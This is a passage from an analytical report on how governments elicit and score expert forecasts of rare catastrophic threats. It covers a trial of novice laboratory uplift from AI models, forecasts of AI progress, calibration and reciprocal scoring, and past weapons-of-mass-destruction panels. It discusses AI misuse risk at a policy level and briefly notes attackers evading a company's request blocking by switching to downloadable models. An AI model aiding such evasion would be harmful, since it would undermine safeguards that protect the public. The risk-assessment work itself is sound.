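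The list of the most accurate individuals is more informative. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial. The top 15 were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If group membership made no difference, there would be about a 1.5% chance that none of the 17 virologists would make the top 15. However, the cut-off was arbitrary, and the result may not apply to virologists' forecasts on other subjects because all 12 questions concerned one trial.

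Even the superforecasters clearly overestimated how often novices with AI models would succeed. If the true success rate had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about 0.4%.

The groups' forecasts of uplift, the increase in ability that comes from access to AI, are harder to fault. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, and the virologists' imply that it would raise the rate by a third. The trial was too small to rule out either, as its results are compatible with anything from a 76% fall to a 162% rise. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Using evidence from all the tasks, they estimate that AI probably multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the range around that estimate includes no effect.

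The virologists' biggest mistake was overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed, more than four times the actual rate. Specialists may forget how hard the work was when they were beginners. Hong and colleagues write that most of the work was considerably harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested, although one task was easier than expected. They also note that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments.

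The novices' opinions suggest another reason why people overrate AI help. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while those who had the models became less convinced that they were helping. Panel members who have only read about a model's test scores resemble the participants without models.

### Revising the risk of an outbreak

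Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. This includes laboratory accidents as well as misuse. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The estimates also moved much closer together, but there is no way to separate the effect of the trial from the effect of seeing other people's forecasts.

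The forecasters then considered hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the people with AI models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold rise in the success rate raised the estimate about fourfold, which makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

These answers are not fully consistent with the earlier ones. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI models to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.7%. This may be partly because a jump from 5% to 25% in a year would itself be a sign of alarmingly fast progress. A ministry that wants to use such estimates should still show forecasters both of their answers and ask them to explain the difference.

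For actual repeats of the trial, the median forecasts of success with AI models were 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. The forecasters may have overcorrected after guessing far too high. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

### Later scorings of AI forecasts

Forecasts made since the tournament have mostly underestimated AI as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts came closer but also underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In August 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was bolder than most, but AI reached 94% by September.

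AI experts have made some very large errors in forecasting AI progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which reports on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

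Todd's examples come mostly from company revenue and tests of AI ability. He found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. As in the laboratory trial, AI systems became much more capable without an equally large change outside the tests.

Some forecasters got the pace of AI roughly right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, most recruited through a newsletter and social media. Most had worked in or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. The table shows their results.

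| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

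They did well on mathematics and slightly overestimated progress on software, but among the AI tests their largest error was on hacking, the one closest to misuse. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. One way a model could get the high rating was by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

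These forecasters underestimated how soon a developer would say that its models helped near-beginners, while Active Site's forecasters overestimated how many beginners would succeed in a laboratory. Both can be true because OpenAI's rating describes what a model could make possible, whereas Active Site counted people who finished the work. The models also differed. According to Epoch AI, the standard was met by GPT-5.2, which was released after the trial ended. A panel on AI biology could make either error, depending on how the organisers word the question.

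A few forecasters overestimated how fast AI would progress. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, describes an unusually fast path to superhuman AI. Two of its creators scored it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70% to 90%. Their error on speed was still smaller than that of many people who thought the scenario extreme.

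All these scorings cover the same short period of rapid progress, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent scorings would. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell between that trend and the slower one before it. If progress slows, the more cautious forecasters will look more accurate.

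Superforecasters have also changed their minds. In November 2025, the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported few differences between them and the experts on its panel, but where the two groups differed, the experts usually expected more progress. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected faster progress on at least one measure. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives both groups' forecasts for when AI will complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the experts' was 2030.

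Even the revised forecasts were soon in doubt. Both groups expected AI to complete tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured an Anthropic model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

### Combining the two kinds of judgment

An estimate of AI misuse depends both on what models will be able to do and on what people will achieve with them. The record suggests that forecasters often underestimate what models will be able to do. There is less evidence that specialists overestimate what people will achieve with them, and it comes mainly from one trial.

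These errors can cancel out and make a panel look accurate. Suppose a panel gives a 10% chance that AI will gain a certain ability within two years, and thinks the ability would add 1 percentage point to the chance of an attack. The panel's estimate of the added risk is then 0.1 points. If the right figures are 50% and 0.2 points, the added risk is also 0.1 points. But once AI gains the ability, the panel will raise its estimate to 1 point, which is five times too high, and the threat will rank higher than it should. Organisers can catch this only if they ask for the two figures separately.

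Putting both groups on one panel avoids relying only on the less accurate group, but it rarely gives the best result. In the trial forecasts, adding 47 experts to the 30 superforecasters raised the median forecast for people with AI models from 16% to 27%, further from the truth. On the four AI results from the tournament, averaging the two groups' probabilities would have given 17%, better than the superforecasters' 9.7% but worse than the experts' 24.6%.

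When the two groups' estimates are far apart, the median of a mixed panel can depend on the choice of one panelist. Suppose five experts each put a threat at 3% and four superforecasters each put it at 0.4%. The median is 3%. If the organisers replace one expert with a superforecaster who agrees with the other four, it drops to 0.4%. They can avoid this by publishing each group's median and averaging the two, so the result doesn't depend on how many people are in each group.

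Giving each group different questions would make better use of what it knows. AI researchers and forecasters with good recent scores on AI could estimate when models will gain an ability, starting from the trend in capabilities. People who have trained beginners could estimate how much that ability would help a novice, after seeing the results of trials like Active Site's. Specialists in crime and terrorism could describe who might attempt an attack, and superforecasters could use that to estimate the yearly probability of an attempt.

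Neither the tournament nor the trial forecasts tested this arrangement. One weakness is that each group depends on the one before it, so if virologists wrongly tell the superforecasters that 30% of novices succeed unaided, that error carries into the final estimate. Everyone should therefore answer every question privately first, even if the analyst later uses only some of the answers. The analyst could also use these answers to see when a group's usual strengths have changed, as the superforecasters' have on AI.

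AI systems could provide another set of forecasts at little cost. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters on a standard set of forecasting questions. In a separate contest, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. The choice of systems mattered a lot, because a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

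Those results come from ordinary questions about future events. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how well AI systems handle conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Many questions about AI misuse are conditional, such as how much a new ability would raise the chance of an attack.

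## Whether calibration questions can show whom to trust on AI catastrophes

A ministry could give domain experts and superforecasters the same calibration questions and put more weight on whoever scores well, instead of choosing between the two groups. This helps only if accuracy on questions with known answers predicts accuracy on the target questions. That is easy to believe when the target is next year's fraud losses. To use the same scores for an engineered pathogen, the ministry has to assume that people who forecast fraud losses well can also judge an event that has never happened, may be decades away and depends on different knowledge.

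### How well past accuracy predicts later accuracy

There is good evidence that forecasting skill lasts. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a competition organised by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. The 2018 season had 326 volunteers forecasting 188 world events, such as election results and the price of gold, and the 2019 season had 547 paid online workers forecasting 398. The correlation between people's accuracy on the first half of a season's questions and their accuracy on the second half was 0.36 to 0.40 for the volunteers and 0.54 to 0.66 for the paid workers, depending on the measure of accuracy.

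If accuracy follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 means that the better of two forecasters in the first half has about a 63% chance of being the better one in the second. At 0.66, the chance is 73%. In the earlier example of two experts, unequal weights beat equal weights only if the organisers picked the better expert more than three times in four. Mistakes about individuals matter less in a crowd of hundreds. Weighting people by past accuracy lowered the crowd's Brier score by 7% to 12% in the first season and by about 5% in the second.

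A track record also takes time to become useful. In the first season, adding past performance did not clearly improve the statistical model until 60 questions had been answered. Before 40 questions, the number of forecasts a person had made was a better guide than their accuracy. That season, weights based on about 50 minutes of tests, mostly of reasoning and thinking style, helped the crowd roughly as much as weights based on past accuracy, but in the next season they helped much less.

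The study also included a rough version of Cooke's approach, in which participants answered true-or-false questions about world politics and said how sure they were. Overconfident people were slightly worse forecasters, with correlations of about −0.14. This is weak evidence against calibration questions, because the quiz tested facts instead of asking for ranges, and its items did not consistently measure any single ability.

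Sources disagree about how long a test has to be. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, while *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) argues that 100 are too few to reveal differences in long-term accuracy. The number needed depends on how big the differences are. A 100-question test can expose bad forecasters but can't reliably rank good ones. Suppose 100 events each have an even chance of happening, and one forecaster correctly says 50% every time. Someone who is always ten points off will still get a better Brier score about one time in seven, while someone who is always 30 points off will do so less than one time in 1,000.

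### Why the skill might not carry over

The questions stayed open for an average of 68 days in one season and 87 in the other. Himmelstein and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results apply to other subjects, but they suspect that past accuracy would be even more informative where forecasters know the subject well.

Forecasts for longer periods are often much less accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review in which 38% to 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did. In another set it describes, 13 of 18 predictions were right, so the success rate also depends on what people were predicting. Lower average accuracy over longer periods does not prove that the best short-range forecasters lose their lead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario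 Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but describes how to extend weights based on track records to long-range questions as an unsolved problem.

Which group does better also depends on the subject of the questions. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts were more accurate on AI, while superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. A ministry that had tested both groups on climate technology would have given more weight to the superforecasters, who did worse on AI.

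### The missing correlation in the 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament allows a more direct check, because the same people forecast both near-term events and catastrophes by 2100. Once 38 near-term questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

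Short-run accuracy may still be useful for judging catastrophes. The correlations are between that accuracy and people's beliefs about 2100, and nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are accurate. Suppose the true risk is 1%. Five people who forecast short-run questions well say 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.2% and 2%, while five who forecast them poorly say 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%. Both groups have a median of 1%, so short-run accuracy is unrelated to worry, but the good forecasters' estimates are generally much closer to the true risk. To look for this pattern, researchers would have to check whether good forecasters' estimates are closer together. Even if they are, those forecasters might share the same mistake.

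If skill carried over strongly from calibration questions to AI catastrophes, and the true risk were far above or below most people's estimates, the accurate forecasters should have leaned in that direction. They did not, so neither side can settle the dispute by claiming that its members are the better forecasters.

Even that conclusion is tentative. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real correlation look weaker. The questions also did little to separate the two sides. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to predict. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability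 forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

If people who rank a threat high and people who rank it low expect the same thing next year, the outcome can't favour either group. Organisers can try out their calibration questions first and keep some that the two groups answer differently.

### Why rare events can't be scored directly

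The obvious way to test experts' forecasts of rare attacks is to wait and count how many happen. Suppose one expert gives every attack on a long list a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. The ministry counts the attacks that occur and sides with the expert whose estimate fits the count better. It wants at most a 5% chance of choosing wrongly, whichever expert is right.

With 300 attacks on the list, the second expert expects three to happen. If she is right, there is only a 5% chance that none does, so a count of zero would be strong evidence against her. But if the first expert is right, there is still a 26% chance of at least one attack, so a single attack would not prove him wrong. The ministry has to require at least three attacks before favoring her estimate over his, and that takes a list of 628. With that list, there is a 5% chance of fewer than three attacks if her estimate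 of 1% is right, and a 3% chance of three or more if his estimate of 0.1% is right.

| Probabilities the two experts give | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 13 |
| 1% and 10% | 61 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 628 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | about 6,300 |

A ministry that tracked ten threats and asked one question about each every year would need 63 years to reach 628 questions. If it accepted a 20% chance of error, it would need about 160 questions, or 16 years. In practice it would need more, because the questions would not be independent. For example, one new AI model could make several kinds of attack more likely at once. The technology would also change many times during the wait.

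*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a 2013 paper by Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock, who wrote that nobody had worked out how to run a forecasting tournament for probabilities below 1%, and that one might take centuries. They are right about one-off catastrophes, but forecasts of events that are rare for each target can be tested sooner if there are many targets. Suppose a panel forecasts how many of 700 water companies will report a ransomware attack next quarter. An expert who thinks each company has a 1% chance expects seven reports, and one who thinks the chance is 0.1% expects fewer than one. At the end of that quarter, the ministry has useful evidence about which expert estimates small probabilities better, unless a single software flaw led to attacks on many of the companies at once.

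People's estimates of small probabilities can also be very unstable. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds ("1 in 10,000") instead of percentages. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, where this result comes up, a member of the institute's staff said he expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants. Morris describes plans to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves on tiny probabilities and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the truth is known. A ministry can run a simple check now by asking for the same probability in both formats, an hour apart.

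### A draft set of questions

The calibration questions below are for a panel that meets in early 2027. Experts would give the usual 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each one.

| Question | Answer due | Part of the target judgment it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In the next laboratory trial of AI help to report, what percentage of novices without AI will finish every core task? | On publication | How hard the work is for beginners |
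| 2. In the next trial in which trained biologists plan laboratory work, how many times higher will the average score be with AI than with the internet alone? | On publication | Uplift for people with training |
| 3. When the UK AI Security Institute next tests models on a simulated company network with active defenders, in what percentage of attempts will the best model succeed? | On publication | What AI can do without human help |
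| 4. How many months after a closed model first reaches a set score on a hacking benchmark will a downloadable model match it? | When it happens | How soon attackers can get the ability without safeguards |
| 5. How many software flaws will the US cybersecurity agency CISA add to its list of flaws under attack next quarter? | End of quarter | How active attackers are |
| 6. What losses from business email fraud will the FBI report for 2026? | Spring 2027 | The size of common harms |
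| 7. What percentage of attempted unauthorised payment fraud, by value, will British banks report having stopped in 2026? | Spring 2027 | How well defences work |
| 8. How many hacking incidents will US health organisations report to the government next quarter? | After the quarter | How often attacks on vital services succeed |
| 9. Of the fraud cases added to the AI Incident Database next quarter, what percentage will name the AI model used? | End of quarter | How well investigators can trace AI's part |
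| 10. How many of 700 named water companies will report a ransomware attack next quarter? | After the quarter | Skill with small probabilities |

A single criminal group that is unusually active in one quarter could affect the answers to all of questions 5, 8 and 10, so an analyst should not count them as fully independent. If question 4 is still unanswered when the ministry needs its ranking, the analyst has to leave it out of the score.

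An expert could also do well on all ten questions without knowing anything about how likely a capable group is to want to release a pathogen, or how many people would die if it released one. Organisers can do little about this, since few groups have tried and the number of deaths in a pandemic can't be checked in advance.

One or two questions on each part are too few to set an expert's weight for that part, because someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time has a 25% chance of getting two out of two right. It is safer to score all ten questions together to spot severely overconfident experts, and to use the answers about a particular part to start a discussion. For example, if a virologist expects 40% of unaided novices to succeed and 7% do, the facilitator should ask her to revisit her estimate of how many people could make a pathogen.

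### Leaked, outdated and secret answers

Experts on AI misuse are unusually likely to know the answers to calibration questions already. Someone who works for an AI company may have seen test results before publication, and a biologist may have advised the team running a trial. The organisers should ask every expert which answers they already know and drop those questions for that expert.

The questions also go out of date quickly. A benchmark question written in September may have an answer by November, or may no longer be difficult enough to separate experts. Questions about statistics published on a fixed schedule stay usable longer, but they are less informative about new abilities. Experts' scores go out of date too, because an expert who judged 2025 models well may have relied on habits that fail with later ones. The ministry should therefore retest experts for each new ranking instead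 of reusing old weights.

Governments and companies hold unpublished test results and records of attacks. These make good calibration questions because the answers exist but most experts can't know them. An institute with access to the secret results could hold the answers and release only each expert's overall score. But experts who see only their scores can't learn much from their mistakes, and outsiders can't check the scoring. The wording of a question may also help attackers. If it asks how many people failed at a particular step in making a virus, attackers learn that this step is worth practising.

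### Scoring experts against other experts

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-range questions, can be used without knowing the true answers. In its original form, organisers divide forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that if everyone expects the other group to work hard and be sensible, the best way to predict its forecast is to work out the truth.

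In their example, three forecasters must predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful work, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all settle on any of these numbers. But if two of them know that the third always works carefully, they can win only by doing the careful work too.

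To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned some participants to a group that could win prizes for forecasts close to the truth, some to a group rewarded for matching a superforecaster panel's forecasts closely, and some to a group whose prizes were awarded by lottery. The scores below measure error relative to the lottery group's average, so lower is better.

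| What won the prize | People | Median error score |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw | 433 | −0.34 |
| Closeness to the truth | 423 | −0.53 |
| Closeness to superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 |

Promising people a reciprocal score improved their forecasts about as much as promising them a true one. On a second measure, which used people's full ranges, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than true scoring but still better than the lottery. The experiment covered ordinary quantities over less than a month, where the superforecasters' answers were a good guide to the truth. A ministry can't learn from it how reciprocal scoring performs when the reference panel knows little.

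Reciprocal scoring is also possible for questions that no future data will answer, such as how many cyberattacks there would have been without AI. Karger and colleagues used it with two teams of a dozen highly accurate forecasters, who estimated how many Americans would die under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies against COVID-19. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using it for existential risks too.

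The method gives people a reason to leave out what only they know. An expert who has seen a secret laboratory result will score better by ignoring it if the other group has not seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams are likely to find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. For a panel of five, the chance is 59%, and AI misuse panels are often closer to five than to 50.

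Errors that every group shares are a more serious problem. The mathematical model behind reciprocal scoring assumes that each person's information is independent and right on average. If everyone's information is wrong in the same direction, each estimate is the truth plus a shared error and a personal error. Comparing people with one another then penalises personal errors but rewards the shared error. In the Active Site trial, for example, a forecaster who said that 5% of novices with AI would succeed would have been almost exactly right, but 22 percentage points from the median forecast. Drawing the groups from different professions helps only if their mistakes differ, and in that trial every group guessed too high.

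The choice of scoring method can change a ranking without any new evidence about the threats. In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' views, as measured by reciprocal scores, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If a ministry weighted people by their reciprocal scores, its estimates would fall. If it weighted them by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, its estimates would probably change little. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with good reciprocal scores also tend to be accurate about the near future, but it is unclear whether they are more accurate about the distant future.

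Asking experts to predict one another's estimates is still useful if the organisers also ask each expert for her own. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an attack at 20%, and the rest of the panel says about 0.2%. If she predicted that the others would say 15%, she did not realise how unusual her view was, and she may have misread the question. Karger and colleagues found in their 2025 paper that the people most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. If she correctly predicted 0.2%, she knew her view was unusual, so she is less likely to have misread the question.

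## How expert panels have misjudged rare threats

Several panels have forecast rare threats by dates that have now passed, so researchers can compare the forecasts with what happened. Some panels made clear mistakes, but the most common complaint, that the experts feared an attack that never came, is often the weakest.

### Attacks that experts thought might come by 2015

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons and national security. Eighty-five replied, including former defence secretaries and a former CIA director. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports their estimates of the chance of four kinds of attack somewhere in the world.

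| Attack | Five years: median | Five years: average | Ten years: median | Ten years: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, report that none of these attacks has happened and conclude that the experts predicted poorly. They also counted the answers in the survey's charts and found that one figure in the table appears to be wrong. The table gives a median of 15% for the chance of a chemical attack within ten years, but only 35 of the 80 answers were below 20%, so the median should be at least 20%.

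The lack of attacks is weaker evidence against the experts than Booker and colleagues suggest. If 29.2% was the right probability for a nuclear attack, the chance of a decade without one was 71%. If all four ten-year averages were right and the attacks were independent, the chance of no attack of any kind was 20%. Lugar thought the risks were connected and put the combined chance of at least one attack at up to 70%, which leaves at least a 30% chance of none.

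As an illustration, Booker and colleagues used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to combine the experts' answers with the absence of attacks. The average probability of a nuclear attack within ten years fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%. The absence of attacks clearly disproved only the forecasts of experts who had been certain, such as the four who gave a nuclear attack a 100% chance.

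Enough years without an event can refute a high estimate of its annual probability. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, quotes the physicist Richard Garwin as putting the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, or perhaps 10%. The blog's author replied that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and suggested a figure about ten times lower. No attack occurred in the following 19 years. The chance of that would have been only 1.4% at a constant risk of 20% a year, compared with 68% at 2% a year. But Garwin's estimate covered a single year, and one year without an attack is only about 1.2 times as likely at 2% as at 20%.

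The Lugar survey also asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, which is a better test because the answer is a number. Only North Korea has acquired them since, and it first tested one in 2006.

| Period | Median forecast of new nuclear states | Experts who expected at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 4 | 69 of 77 |
| Twenty years | 6 | 60 of 63 |

Nine countries had built nuclear weapons in the previous sixty years, or about 1.5 per decade. A forecast based on that rate would have been much closer than the panel's median. Prevention may explain part of the error, since Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 and several governments spent years trying to restrain Iran, but the panel had still expected new nuclear states to appear almost three times as fast as in the past. Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), written by one of the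 respondents as the survey's five-year deadline approached, called the findings pessimistic.

### What was wrong with the survey itself

The survey's vague wording would be a fault even if every attack it asked about had happened. It asked about a "major" chemical attack with "numerous fatalities" without defining either term. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs carrying chlorine, and most of the people killed died from the explosions, not the gas. Experts who disagreed about whether to count such bombings could give different probabilities while expecting the same events.

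Almost everyone answered almost every question, even though Booker and colleagues note that no one on the panel was an expert on every subject. Each question about an attack got between 79 and 83 answers. Many people also seem to have written "50%" when they meant "I don't know." Across the eight questions about attacks, 12.3% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with 4.5% in the band below and 3.7% in the band above. The effect on the results was modest. If all those answers were exactly 50%, dropping them would lower the ten-year average for a nuclear attack from 29% to 25% and leave the four threats in the same order.

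Lugar's survey gives little reason to rank nuclear, biological and chemical attacks in any particular order, although the dirty bomb did stand out from the nuclear attack. His report called a biological attack within five years slightly more likely than a nuclear one, based on average estimates of 19.7% and 16.4%. But Booker and colleagues estimate that the type of weapon and the time period together explained only 8% of the variation in people's answers. The rest came from other factors, such as who was answering or how they understood the question. Comparing each expert's own answers across the four threats would be a fairer test, but Lugar never published individual answers.

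The panel may also have been inclined to overestimate the risk. Lugar and his staff chose people they knew and respected, and the survey was meant to draw attention to the spread of weapons. None of the respondents thought their country spent too much on preventing it, and 79% thought it spent too little. In an appendix to the same study, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quote the journalist Carl Bialik's argument that weapons experts gain prominence and funding when a risk seems greater. This incentive is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that anyone inflated an estimate.

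Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found 119 later documents that cited it, of which 105 used it without serious criticism and only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. Baxter and colleagues reproduce a news headline that gave a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act within a decade, but 70% was Lugar's upper figure for an attack with any of the four kinds of weapon.

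### A Delphi panel that stayed divided

A panel can follow a recognised method and still fail to agree. In 2015, Crystal Boddie and colleagues published a Delphi study of biological attack in *Science*. A blog post summarising the study, *Risk* (2015), reports that the 59 participants included current and former US officials, academics and people from industry. Although participants could revise their estimates of the chance of an attack affecting at least 100 people within ten years, these ranged from 1% to 100%, with an average of 57.5%.

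Nobody has publicly identified such an attack since. If the average estimate of 57.5% was right, there was a 42.5% chance of no attack, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether the average was accurate.

The bigger problem is that the average hides disagreement. If half the panel had said 15% and the other half 100%, the average would also have been 57.5%, a figure nobody on the panel would have believed. The result also depended on who was on the panel, since participants with a background in biology gave lower estimates and baby boomers tended to give higher ones than younger people did.

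A base rate would have given the panel a common starting point. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella on restaurant salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill. If that was the only comparable attack in the fifty years before the study, the chance per decade was about 18%. Participants might have had good reasons to estimate a chance three times higher, such as cheaper biotechnology or secret intelligence, but a ministry would need to know those reasons before relying on the estimate.

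### Warnings that may prevent the attack

A correct warning can look wrong if people act on it. In December 2008, a US commission on weapons of mass destruction warned that an attack was more likely than not. As quoted in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, the forecast applied only if the world failed to act "decisively and with great urgency." *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* (D'Agostino and Martin, 2009) gives the deadline, the end of 2013, but omits the condition in its summary. Without the condition, the warning looks like an unconditional forecast that failed.

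Suppose one panel puts the chance of an attack at 40% if nobody acts, and another puts it at 4%. If the government does nothing, the chance of no attack is 60% if the first panel is right and 96% if the second is, so seeing no attack slightly favours the second panel. If the government acts and cuts the risk to an eighth, those chances become 95% and 99.5%, and it learns almost nothing about which panel was right when no attack comes.

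But an organisation can excuse a failed warning this way only if it shows that someone acted and that the action could have made a difference. In 2010, the commission gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, so by its own account an important part of the condition was unmet. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the commission had exaggerated the threat and that such forecasts often ignored how hard it would be for terrorists to organise and carry out an attack.

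There is even less reason to think that the Lugar survey prevented anything, because Booker and colleagues found little evidence that it changed minds or policy. Other efforts may well have reduced the risk, including the programme Lugar had helped create to secure former Soviet weapons. But that programme was already running when the experts answered the survey, so they should have taken it into account.

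Organisers can avoid much of this confusion by asking for two probabilities, one assuming present defences and one assuming a specified improvement. They should also track events that would precede an attack, such as arrests, thefts of material and failed attempts. Successful prevention often leaves some of these traces, but deterring an attacker before they start leaves none.

### Treating attackers' choices as chance events

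Asking for both probabilities also matters because attackers can respond to a defence. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), dozens of bioweapons experts estimated the probability of each step of an attack, such as terrorists selecting a target, selecting a pathogen and obtaining it. Analysts multiplied these probabilities along each possible path and combined the results with computer estimates of the harm.

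Parnell and colleagues belonged to a National Research Council committee that reviewed the assessment at the department's request. They objected that it treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or equipment failures. They wrote that experts judging the September 11 attacks this way would have multiplied small probabilities for the target and the weapon and dismissed the risk as insignificant.

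That example is not entirely fair. Any single plot described in detail is unlikely, but the probabilities of all the possible plots can still add up to a high total. The method goes wrong more clearly when a government uses it to choose defences.

Suppose experts think that terrorists who attack have a 70% chance of using agent A, which would kill 10,000 people, and a 30% chance of using agent B, which would kill 8,000. The expected toll of an attack is 9,400 deaths. A vaccine would cut the deaths from agent A to 1,000. If the analyst keeps the terrorists' choices at 70% and 30%, the expected toll falls to 3,100. But if the terrorists learn of the vaccine and always use agent B, the toll is 8,000. The vaccine then saves 1,400 lives per attack instead of 6,300, and a defence that works against both agents might be a better use of the money. An analyst could make the same mistake when an AI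 company blocks dangerous requests, by assuming that attackers won't switch to a model they can download.

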